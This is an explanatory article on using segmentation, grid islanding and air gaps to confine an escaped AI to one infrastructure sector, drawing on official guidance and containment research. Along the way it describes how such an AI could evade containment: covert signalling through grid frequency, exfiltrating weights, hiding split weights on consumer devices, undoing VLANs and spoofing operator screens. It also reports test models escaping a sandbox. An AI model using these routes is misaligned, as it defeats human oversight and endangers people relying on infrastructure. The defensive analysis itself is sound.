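# Network segmentation, grid islanding and air gaps as ways to confine an AI failure to one infrastructure sector

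## How power grids and industrial control networks are connected

Network segmentation, grid islanding and air gaps are ways of isolating part of an infrastructure system. Segmentation divides a computer network into parts and controls the traffic between them. Islanding splits an electricity grid into pieces that keep running separately. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so data crosses only when a person carries it. Engineers developed these practices to deal with storms, equipment faults and, later, hackers. AI systems are now entering the same plants and control rooms, which raises the question of whether these practices could confine an AI that has escaped human control to a single sector, such as electricity, and what that sector would lose by running on its own. No utility has yet faced this situation. The answer depends largely on how the systems are connected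 in normal operation.

### Office networks and plant networks

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) defines operational technology (OT) as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with partner agencies, including some from six other countries, and the definition comes from the US standards institute NIST. Pump controllers and the computers in a grid control room are both OT. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, billing, payroll and document stores. A billing server that stops for an hour costs money and frustrates people, but a controller that does the wrong thing can burn out a transformer or injure somebody. Owners therefore keep OT equipment in service for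 a long time and hesitate to patch or restart it.

Office networks and industrial control networks were once largely separate, because control equipment ran on its makers' own protocols over dedicated wires. Companies connected them because traders and planners wanted live plant data, vendors wanted to service their products remotely, and standard servers cost less than specialised ones. The two networks now often share infrastructure as well as data. *CI Fortify*, a guide to isolating vital systems from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, lists what operational technology (OT) often shares with the office side: switches and routers, virtual machine hosts, storage, backup, login and name services, and clocks. Because of this sharing, a control room can depend on a corporate login server that nobody thought of as part of the grid.

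### From the control room to the breaker

Suppose a utility wants to take a high-voltage line out of service for repairs. The operator sees the line on a screen in the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers measurements from remote equipment every few seconds and carries commands back. A set of programs called the energy management system uses those measurements to estimate the state of the whole network and calculate what would overload if a given line went out. If the calculation shows no overloads, the operator selects the breaker on the screen, waits for the substation equipment to confirm the selection, and gives the command to open it.

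A SCADA server turns the command into a short message and sends it over a telecoms link. Some utilities own fibre along their lines, while others rent capacity. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to look for carrier networks, point-to-point radio, mobile, satellite and Wi-Fi when they map their connections. At the far end, a substation controller, often a device called a remote terminal unit, receives the message and passes it to the equipment that controls the breaker. An electrical contact closes and current flows through the breaker's trip coil, which releases a latch. Stored energy then drives the breaker's main contacts apart, opening the line. The breaker's new position is reported back along the same path, and the symbol on the operator's screen changes.

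A much shorter route to that trip coil starts at a protective relay in the substation, which measures the current and voltage on the line and trips the breaker when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. The relay acts in a fraction of a second, without a command from the control room. Modern relays are themselves small networked computers, so they can be a weak point as well as a safeguard. Cutting the telecoms link blocks the long route to the breaker but leaves the local one working. A substation that loses contact with its control room keeps carrying power and clearing faults, and a technician on site can still open a breaker by hand.

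Waterworks, pipelines and factories have much the same chain, except that a programmable logic controller takes the place of the substation controller and the command operates a valve or a motor.

### One frequency for everybody

Most power grids run on alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is 60 cycles a second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. All the generators on a connected alternating-current grid turn in step, so they share one frequency. Engineers call a set of grids connected this way a synchronous area. One reaches from Portugal to Turkey, and another covers most of Texas. The Texas grid trades power with its neighbours over direct-current links, whose converters transfer energy between the grids without synchronizing their frequencies.

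Power lines store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. When customers draw more power than the turbines feed in, the difference comes from the rotational energy of the spinning machines. They all slow down together, gradually because of their inertia, and the grid's frequency falls. Automatic controls then let more steam, gas or water into the turbines. If the frequency keeps falling, relays start disconnecting blocks of customers, which is called load shedding. The whole synchronous area shares these changes in frequency as long as its alternating-current lines stay connected, so a power plant failure in Spain lowers the frequency in Poland within seconds.

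A system operator keeps electricity supply and demand in balance. In Texas, the operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), whose *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists about 1,250 generating units with more than 142.6 gigawatts of capacity, serving some 27 million customers. Software already does much of the balancing. Every few minutes, a dispatch program calculates how much each plant should produce and at what price, within the limits of the lines. Operators also have to plan for balance hours, days and years ahead, as the physicist Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory noted in a talk reported in POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. He said that the number of plausible futures can run into the billions and that operators today examine a handful. AI is attractive in large part because it could examine many more.

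### Two ties between utilities

A utility is connected to its neighbours by power lines, which carry energy and keep their systems at a shared frequency, and by data links, which carry measurements, schedules and instructions. Control centres exchange readings throughout the day, commonly over the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol, and the system operator needs a link to the plants it dispatches. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates these connections with a fictitious transmission company. SCADA, the energy management system and the substations' control and safety systems are inside the network boundary, and connections cross it to remote workers, corporate systems, grid peers and the independent system operator. Real utilities may have more connections, since vendors often keep remote access for maintenance and some functions run in the cloud.

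Utilities are connected by both power lines and data links, and cutting one kind of connection leaves the other in place. If a utility disconnects every external data link but keeps its power lines connected, software can no longer cross the network. But if something inside the utility trips several large power plants, frequency still falls throughout the synchronous area. If the utility instead opens the breakers on all its tie lines, it becomes an electrical island, and frequency disturbances no longer pass between it and its neighbours. A program on its servers can still reach a neighbour's control centre over the data links for as long as the telecoms equipment has power.

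Disconnecting the power lines between grids prevents neighbouring grids from helping in an emergency. Cutting the data links, the Australian Signals Directorate warns, interrupts exchanges with other utilities and dispatch operators and forces staff to return to manual procedures.

### Where AI sits today

CISA and its partners sort AI uses by the Purdue model, a long-standing scheme that arranges a plant's equipment in levels, from field devices at the bottom to business networks at the top. Their examples include both established and potential uses, so they show where AI can be used but don't count actual deployments. The last column below shows whether the AI in each example advises a person or changes something itself.

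| Level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models | Neither |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state | Can act |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Early warning of equipment trouble | Advises |
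| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Advises |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for office work, threat detection, autonomous cyber defence | Both |

Older, narrower predictive models are most common at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This is somewhat reassuring because the most capable and least predictable systems are mostly on the office side. But the top row of the hierarchy also includes autonomous defence tools for both OT and IT, and a tool that can block traffic or disable accounts in the plant network can affect the plant from outside it.

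ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, says it uses two machine-learning tools to forecast how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. One forecast is the average of seven models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. The results go to an internal web platform where staff analyse market conditions. ERCOT lists language models only as a potential use, in which a model would read live grid data and recommend actions to the operators, including load shedding in an emergency.

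Another ERCOT project, still in development in August 2025, is a tool for finding errors in market prices. Most of these errors came from faulty data entering the dispatch program, without anyone issuing a wrong command, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months under the existing rule-based checks. An AI forecast that fed such a program directly, without human review, would therefore in effect be acting rather than advising.

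PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, concluded in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI has enormous potential but will not realise it overnight. In *Machine Learning Curves*, Walton (2026) reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with MIT on machine learning for studies of new grid connections. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon's cloud division to test AI assistants for control-room staff. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, the researchers want to augment human oversight and are running their trials in the laboratory's own operations centre.

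T&D World's *Deloitte* covers the consultancy's April 2026 poll of executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. All of the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68 percent generative AI, and 38 percent agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). These figures are weak evidence about whether people or AI systems operate breakers, because they combine trials with working systems and the poll concerned resilience against storms and wildfires, where the most mature uses were equipment inspection, early fault detection and outage management.

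AI that takes actions is easier to find outside the control room. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, a RAND report, describes systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that move consumption to cheaper hours. RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that the first kind more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. The second kind improved reserves but did little for prices. These systems matter for containment because they change demand, which changes grid frequency. Enough of them could therefore disturb a grid without touching any utility's computers, though RAND did not model that case.

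In thousands of simulations, RAND researchers increased the number of grid operators equipped with AI. Past some point, the performance of the whole grid declined. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, which operators without it struggled to understand and respond to. The result comes from a working paper, and nothing in the simulations was out of control. Still, it suggests that one operator's AI can cause problems for another operator that has none.

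### What the official guidance asks for

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners distinguish passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. A passive system's recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The guidance advises caution with active systems because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It says owners should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and "almost certainly" not let language models make safety decisions. Owners should also prefer designs that push data out of the plant network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the network.

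Some vendors now sell OT devices with built-in AI, and CISA notes that these may need an internet connection to work. A utility that buys one without checking may therefore add a new data link. The guidance advises buyers to ask whether the product can run on the premises and to insist on being able to turn the AI features off.

Binding security standards for the North American bulk grid, known as NERC CIP, already hold back the use of cloud computing. ERCOT, which must meet them, says their definitions may need revision before the cloud can properly accommodate critical grid systems. Some in the industry want the rules loosened to give AI agents the electronic access that vetted and trained employees have. A commentator on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, argues that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, because nobody can definitively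 audit a large language model or be sure that a fault in it will not return in another form. That reasoning might also rule out human operators, who cannot be fully audited either, but they can at least answer questions afterwards. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct after the fact what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

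Nearly all these schemes fall back on a person who can run the equipment without the AI. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes that skill, and they advise owners to keep training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear in the plant.

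## What confining an AI to one sector would require

A utility can do without its AI if its staff can run the plant by hand. Keeping that AI away from other operators' plants is a separate task, which arises only once someone has lost control of the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

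That definition excludes most software faults. A forecasting model that feeds bad numbers into a dispatch program for months does real damage, but staff can switch it off the day they discover the problem. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), uses a broader definition that covers any AI operating outside human control in ways its developers or users did not intend, however hard it is to stop. The stricter definition suits this question better because nobody would cut a power company off from its neighbours over a fault that a technician can fix.

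### Containment, neutralisation and the off switch

Containment means stopping an AI, and the harm it does, from reaching beyond a stated boundary, though the AI may still be running inside. Neutralisation means removing or disabling the contained AI so that operators can safely reopen the boundary. Gruetzemacher puts containment before neutralisation and accepts that an AI may survive containment, as long as it can no longer operate freely. His containment measures target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power that an AI needs to work at global scale, largely by depriving it of them. Confining an AI to one sector is a narrower aim, since the AI keeps its servers and electricity, at least at first, and loses only its routes out of the sector.

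Prevention comes earlier, while people still control the system. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes one form of it as "bounded deployment". The owner restricts in advance what the AI may do and what it can connect to, requires human approval for some actions and keeps a way to undo them. The same firewall can count as prevention while the owner controls the AI and as containment after that control is lost, when the AI may be working against it.

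Switching the AI off could also be difficult. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many of them and cannot be shut down at a single point. A developer can still act on its own machines. OpenAI's revised procedure requires responders to pause a suspicious agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Governments are less able to intervene. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. Cutting the power might also achieve little, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

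A shutdown also requires finding every copy of the AI. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point raises this objection in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, noting that AI now runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres. To contain the AI, a utility instead has to know every connection that leads out of the area where the copies are, and it can list those connections years ahead. Containment also lets the utility keep supplying customers, which it could not do if it switched off every computer the AI might have touched. However, it leaves an uncontrolled AI next to the utility's equipment for a while.

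### Three places the AI could be

The effect of cutting a connection depends on where the AI is running. The three cases below are thought experiments, though the conditions for them are developing. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

In the operator-hosted case, the AI runs on a utility's own control servers, perhaps having begun as an assistant with permission to send switching commands. If the utility disconnects its outside data links, the AI can no longer reach a neighbour's control centre, but the route from the SCADA server to the utility's own breakers is still open. The utility therefore also needs to disconnect its control servers from its substations and have people there take over. It has to do this without remote help from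 the vendor, whose link it has just removed. Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, made a related point in a talk covered by Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, an article in the Czech trade press. He said an air gap protects against an outside AI but not one the operator runs inside the network, so he would ban AI from isolated networks altogether.

In the cloud-hosted case, the AI runs in a distant data centre and acts through a vendor's maintenance link, a cloud service or a stolen password. This is the most favourable case for the utility, because disconnecting removes the AI's access. However, the AI may already have changed a relay setting or scheduled a command for the following night, and these changes keep working after the link has gone. Disconnecting also protects only one sector, so the AI can move on to others, such as water. To contain it, every other sector within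 its reach would have to disconnect as well, or somebody would have to stop it where it runs.

In the vendor-wide case, one supplier has installed the same AI at many utilities. Thapa and colleagues describe how trouble could spread this way, although their example starts with a human attacker. A transmission operator uses a vendor's assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. The attacker tampers with one of those sources or with a model update. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks procedurally correct but is unsafe, and a tired operator accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same false information. If the vendor supplies twenty operators, the same failure could occur at all of them, even if no network cable connects them.

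In the vendor-wide case, a single utility that disconnects blocks further updates and stops its own copy of the AI from reaching others, but the copies elsewhere keep running. All the affected utilities therefore have to disconnect at about the same time. Even then, each still has a copy inside its network, as in the operator-hosted case.

### Six premises

The case for containment rests on six claims:

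1. The AI lies within a boundary that operators can name.
2. They can close every crossing of that boundary.
3. The isolated part and the rest of the system can each keep running, or people can restart them.
4. The means of cutting is not in the AI's hands.
5. Someone may order the cut, and does so in time.
6. The cost stays bearable until someone has removed the AI.

The boundary has to be in place beforehand because operators cannot isolate an AI they have not located. Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of physically locating an AI as one reason a power cut might fail. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may not work if the AI has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A utility's isolation plan cannot contain an AI that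 has already copied itself to rented servers abroad.

One overlooked connection can be enough to defeat the confinement. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and took over servers at the AI company Hugging Face. By Vaughan's account, the barrier was a software setting on a shared cloud machine, and the models got around it through one overlooked service. The test environment was very different from a power plant, and a physically disconnected cable would have been harder to get past. But a utility could easily make the same mistake of working from an incomplete list of connections.

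If the parts of a grid cannot survive separation, the cut itself causes a blackout. Both sides of the boundary have to survive, because a region that loses its imports can collapse even while the isolated utility keeps running. Surviving separation includes being able to restart, since a grid that goes dark for some hours and then recovers may still have contained the failure.

An AI that controls the firewall or the breakers on the tie lines can block a disconnection, reverse it or make the operator's screen show one that never happened. Gruetzemacher proposes a fail-safe mechanism that disconnects by default if it is compromised. This works better for data than for power. A plant that can run alone will tolerate a dead network link for some time, but suddenly losing a heavily loaded tie line is a disturbance that grid operators try to avoid. An AI that understood the default could also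 trigger the disconnection on purpose.

The order to disconnect a sector may come too late or not at all. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Officials also have little practice, apart from exercises such as the one in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which used a simulated National Security Council.

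The cost of isolation is hard to plan for because it keeps growing until specialists are confident that the AI is gone, and nobody yet knows how long that takes. After a storm, by contrast, crews can estimate when a line will be back in service. Gruetzemacher suggests using a containment measure only when the damage from the incident would be of roughly the same order as the damage from the measure. This requires a break-even calculation with very uncertain inputs.

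Containment requires all six premises to hold, so a strong case for five does not make up for a weak case for the sixth. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 90 percent chance of holding. If the six were independent, they would all hold about 53 percent of the time. They are probably linked, since an AI that controls the firewalls can both keep a crossing open and delay detection. Depending on how they are linked, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. The later sections test the premises against physics, past grid separations, cyber incidents, law and cost figures.

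### Two boundaries around the same equipment

For electricity, "every crossing" includes both power lines and data links. Cutting one kind leaves the other in place, so the electrical and network boundaries must coincide. This conclusion is inferred from how the connections work, not from a test or an incident.

When a utility islands its grid to contain an AI failure, the harm stays inside the island only if every device the AI can still command is inside it too. For example, a utility might own a wind farm connected to a neighbour's grid and run it from its own control room over private fibre. If an AI took over the control servers, the utility might open its tie lines and disconnect from the internet but overlook the fibre. The utility would then be an electrical island, but the AI could still trip the wind farm on the neighbour's grid.

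An island much larger than the area the AI can command is less dangerous than one that is too small. No power disturbance crosses the electrical boundary, but some customers of a second utility share a grid frequency with equipment the AI can command when they could have stayed on the main grid. If the electrical boundary cannot exactly match the boundary of the AI's control, the electrical one should therefore be wider.

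The boundaries of grid islands and computer networks will rarely match by accident. Engineers who split a grid look for boundaries that leave generation and demand roughly balanced on each side, while the boundaries of a computer network follow ownership, contracts and old purchasing decisions. A workable island might contain half of one utility's grid and a third of another's, and both companies would then have to divide their control systems along the same boundary.

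A network cut alone could be enough if the AI controls little capacity. Large grids hold reserves to cover the sudden loss of a big power plant, so an AI that can trip less capacity than that mainly affects its own utility. Islanding becomes more necessary as the AI controls more megawatts, and in the vendor-wide case the total is summed across all utilities that have a copy.

More speculatively, copies of the AI on the same grid could also use its shared frequency to communicate. A copy that can switch enough load on and off would move the frequency slightly, and a copy elsewhere could measure the change. This channel would be extremely slow, but a signal to start needs very little capacity. Water companies avoid the problems of a shared frequency because pumps in different towns do not have to turn in step, but they still depend on an electricity supply.

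### Accidents, adversaries and the danger of reopening

Gruetzemacher divides the incidents that people could still recover from, at great cost, into two kinds. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how systems interact or because they have long depended on them. For instance, many AI agents may react to each other faster than people can follow, or staff may gradually lose the skills to run the equipment themselves.

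Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents that involve fast interaction. These are automatic measures that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range. Disconnecting the systems often solves most of the problem, because the harmful dynamics stop once the systems no longer affect each other. Because an adversary adapts, he proposes escalating measures against it. People deliberately authorise each step, with more drastic steps requiring approval from higher levels of government, and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

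He also sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption of infrastructure they justify.

| Class | Disruption it justifies | Measures against an adversarial AI | Measures against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local, up to a single facility | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Segmenting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency limits on computing |
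| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries, separating infrastructure at borders |

Disconnecting one sector's data links would be a Class 1 measure. Splitting its grid into islands falls somewhere between Classes 1 and 2, since it interferes with the power system but aims to keep customers supplied. Gruetzemacher himself doubts that many incidents will fall between one data centre and something far larger, because an AI that has spread at all has probably spread widely. If he is right, confinement to one sector will often be either more than necessary or not enough. He presents this as likely but gives no data, and his reasoning fits an AI that spreads itself better than one that a vendor has sold only to power companies.

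Gruetzemacher's framework leaves detection out of scope, although an operator would need it first, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling an accident from an adversary matters a great deal in practice. Control room staff who see breakers opening without a command have no quick way of knowing which they are facing. Mistaking an accident for an adversary leads to days of unnecessary isolation. The reverse mistake is worse, because staff would reset the circuit-breaker and reconnect the AI.

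Gruetzemacher writes that reopening without neutralisation "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions". The AI may have been only idle or cut off, and when the links return it regains its old opportunities and could even be better placed than before. In his example, an AI splits up its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and hides the pieces on consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the program finds reports that the emergency measures are being relaxed, it reassembles the AI, which can now draw on what it learned from the failed attempt. A utility that restores its servers from a backup made after the AI arrived may also reinstall whatever it has just removed.

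Who can neutralise the AI differs between the three cases. A utility with the AI on its own servers can wipe or replace them, and Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone. He considers this unlikely at the scale of a society, but replacing the equipment in one company's control room would cost much less. In the cloud-hosted case, the utility can clean up only what the AI left behind. The AI itself is on someone else's machines, so the utility has to stay disconnected until a cloud provider or a government has dealt with it, or reconnect and risk that it is still active. In the vendor-wide case, no utility can get the shared links back until the slowest one has finished.

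### Why a sector is a different problem from the internet

Vermeer considers the extreme case of an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being and the continuity of the US government. He examines only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. Another measure, which he calls highly speculative, is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or use up its computing power.

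His third option, shutting down the internet, comes closest to containment. He examines three ways of doing it:

- The large backbone networks could withdraw the routes they announce to other networks. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the US government would need control of almost all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
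- Crews could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the landing points of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Private links and satellites would remain, and Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet, while hospitals, banks and utilities struggled with the outage.

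Vermeer expressly excludes local measures such as network segmentation and cutting power to data centres, so his pessimism does not automatically extend to them. Most of the obstacles he describes come from the internet's scale and design. The internet has thousands of owners in many jurisdictions, and its traffic can be rerouted around a break. A utility owns its end of every link and can unplug it without a foreign company's consent. Its engineers can keep the number of links small and practise disconnecting them. An AI that could configure new routes across the internet would have no connection to use once the last cable was unplugged and no modem remained, although confirming that no modem remains is hard. Vermeer concludes that authorities would do better to prepare rapid local, regional and national responses with their partners than to count on one global action.

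However, isolating a single sector stays useful for less time than a larger cut. Gruetzemacher describes a brief phase in which a capable AI has become independent but has not yet secured backup sites, so it still relies on computers people can identify. A sector-sized boundary is useful in that phase and loses much of its value afterwards. It may also fail against an AI far more capable than any person. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses this dispute in reply to RAND's more hopeful view.

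A sector that can run by itself would still be useful if the AI had already escaped. Vermeer expects an internet shutdown to disrupt industrial control systems, among other functions, and a power company that had practised isolation would be hurt less. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order drastic measures when they know the harm will be manageable. If so, a utility's practice at isolation could make a wider shutdown easier to order, even if the utility failed to confine an AI to its own network.

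## Segmented control networks

A utility that wants to practise isolation must choose where to disconnect its control network. Most of the options are boundaries that engineers set years earlier, when they divided the network into segments to stop faults and intruders from spreading. How much those boundaries help against an AI depends on what enforces them and which side the AI is running on.

### Segmentation, separation and isolation

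A segmented network has controlled crossings between its parts, but the parts may still share equipment. A single switch can carry both office email and breaker commands, kept apart only by its settings. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the stricter term "physical separation" only for operational technology (OT) networks that share no active equipment with other networks, counting switches, routers, repeaters and computers as active. It adds that nobody should be able to control the plant's backup generators or battery supplies from the less critical side. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a system and keep it running on its own.

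A company can have separate networks and still be unable to isolate them. Suppose a water company runs its pump controls on their own cables and switches, but the controllers get the time from a server at head office. If the company cuts that link, the controllers' clocks may slowly drift apart. Installing a clock on the control network would remove that dependence. An operator that cannot isolate its plant may have to stop it during an attack, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021 after a breach of its office network.

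### Levels, zones and the buffer between them

Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed the Purdue model in the early 1990s to organise computing in factories, and security engineers later adopted it. Its levels run from field devices at 0 to business networks at 4 and 5. Security engineers used these levels to restrict traffic. Under their rule, equipment should communicate only with the levels next to its own, so an office computer should never open a connection to a pump controller.

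The plant network meets the office network between levels 3 and 4, where designers usually put a buffer called a demilitarised zone or level 3.5. A server in the plant copies its measurements to a second server in the buffer, and office staff read the copy. Engineers working remotely log in to an intermediate computer in the buffer, called a jump host, and start a second session from there into the plant network. No connection runs directly between the two networks, so an intruder in the office network has to take over a machine in the buffer before trying to enter the plant network.

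Newer equipment often doesn't follow this pattern. A vibration sensor that reports to its maker's cloud service connects the bottom of the hierarchy directly to the internet, as would some of the AI-equipped devices that CISA warns buyers about.

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, is more flexible. The owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and treats every communication path between zones as a conduit with its own rules. A system that shuts down an overheating boiler can have a zone to itself, even though the Purdue model puts it on the same level as the ordinary controllers beside it. The owner then chooses a target security level for each zone, from 1 to 4, according to the attacker it has in mind:

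- Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people who know control systems.
- Level 4 covers the same attacks with large resources and strong motivation behind them.

From level 3 upwards, the standard requires an "island mode" that can block all communication across the system's boundary. It also requires the boundary to close if the equipment guarding it fails. Together these are very close to what an operator would want against an AI, but the standard does not require them of an owner who chose level 2.

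AI also weakens the reasoning for choosing a level. An owner may have picked level 2 because few criminals understood its controllers. Thapa and colleagues find that AI tools lower that barrier, and that some techniques from office networks may also work on control systems. They add that an attacker still needs access, knowledge of the industrial process and the site's engineering details. An AI that a utility has installed as a control-room assistant would already have all three.

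### What each crossing lets through

A firewall checks each message against a list of rules and either passes or drops it. Simpler firewalls check the sender's address, the destination and the type of connection, while some industrial models also check which command the message contains. None of them can identify who composed a permitted message, so if the rules allow the SCADA server to send switching commands to a substation, they also allow an AI on that server to send them.

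A data diode uses hardware rather than filtering rules to keep traffic flowing one way. Typically, a light source on one side of an optical fibre faces a receiver on the other, with no hardware to send anything back. Most network protocols require an acknowledgement, so the designer has to add a computer on each side to act as the other end of the connection. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to take specialist advice first, because a badly deployed diode can disrupt the plant.

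The direction of a data diode matters more for an AI than for an ordinary hacker. Plants usually point diodes outwards, so that measurements can leave but nothing can come in. This stops a cloud-hosted AI from sending commands through that diode, but an operator-hosted AI could still send data out. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte of model weights would cross in a little over two hours, although something on the other side would have to assemble and run them. Pointing the diode inwards would keep the AI's data in but expose the plant to anything sent from outside.

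| Crossing | What can still pass | What keeps out the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual local area network | Whatever the switch settings allow | The configuration of shared equipment |
| Firewall | Any message that fits the rules | The rules and the firewall's own software |
| Buffer zone | Copied data, files and relayed remote sessions | Two sets of rules and the machines in between |
| Data diode | Data in one direction | Hardware |
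| Unplugged cable | Nothing on that link | The gap, until somebody plugs it back in |

The first row describes the weakest arrangement. A virtual local area network (VLAN) is a group of devices that a switch treats as a separate network, although the group shares hardware, and often cables, with other groups. Engineers like VLANs because they cost almost nothing and take minutes to set up, but anyone with administrator rights over the switch can remove them just as quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call such administrative controls "minimally effective" between vital and non-vital systems, and accept them only as an interim step. They also warn that when software configures a whole network from one place, an attacker can exploit the layer between the policy an engineer enters and the settings the devices receive. An AI that got into the network management system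 could undo all of this separation without physical access to the equipment.

### The CI Fortify steps

The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand published their joint CI Fortify advice on isolation in July 2026. They had state-sponsored hackers and criminals in mind and did not write it for a loss of control over AI. It has six steps:

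1. Identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify the critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, and set a target for what they must receive, for instance in megawatts.
3. Group equipment by how critical it is and how far the operator trusts it.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems and mark where the operator could cut it.
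5. Build the separation and the isolation points.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The second step makes the others easier. A utility can disconnect very few of its links if it has to keep every customer supplied, settle every market trade and send every bill on time. It can disconnect more if it has agreed to supply hospitals and waterworks first, and it then knows in advance what counts as success.

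In the fourth step, the operator records who owns each connection, what kind of information it carries and how long the service can run without it. The agencies want operators to update this list as part of routine changes. For containing an AI, it is the most valuable document in the process, because it is the only evidence that operators can close every connection. It also shows every weak point, which is a reason to keep it off any server the AI can read. The agencies recommend a printed copy of the isolation plan, though mainly so that staff can consult it when systems are down.

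Physical isolation is difficult for a transmission company because its substations may be hundreds of kilometres apart. A company with its own fibre can reserve particular strands or wavelengths for control traffic. One that rents capacity from a telecoms carrier cannot physically isolate the link, so the agencies advise it to treat the carrier as potentially hostile and encrypt all traffic, using a dedicated device at each end. Encryption keeps a cloud-hosted AI from reading or forging messages on the carrier's network, but it does not stop an AI on the utility's own SCADA server from sending harmful commands. That server is at the trusted end of the encrypted tunnel, so the tunnel encrypts the AI's commands and delivers them to the substation as valid traffic.

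The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only one or a few can miss a dependency. During isolation, staff should keep checking that the networks remain separated. They can inspect the routing tables, which list the paths traffic may take, and regularly test whether either network can still reach the other. If the AI runs on the operator's own systems, staff would need to run these checks from equipment it cannot alter.

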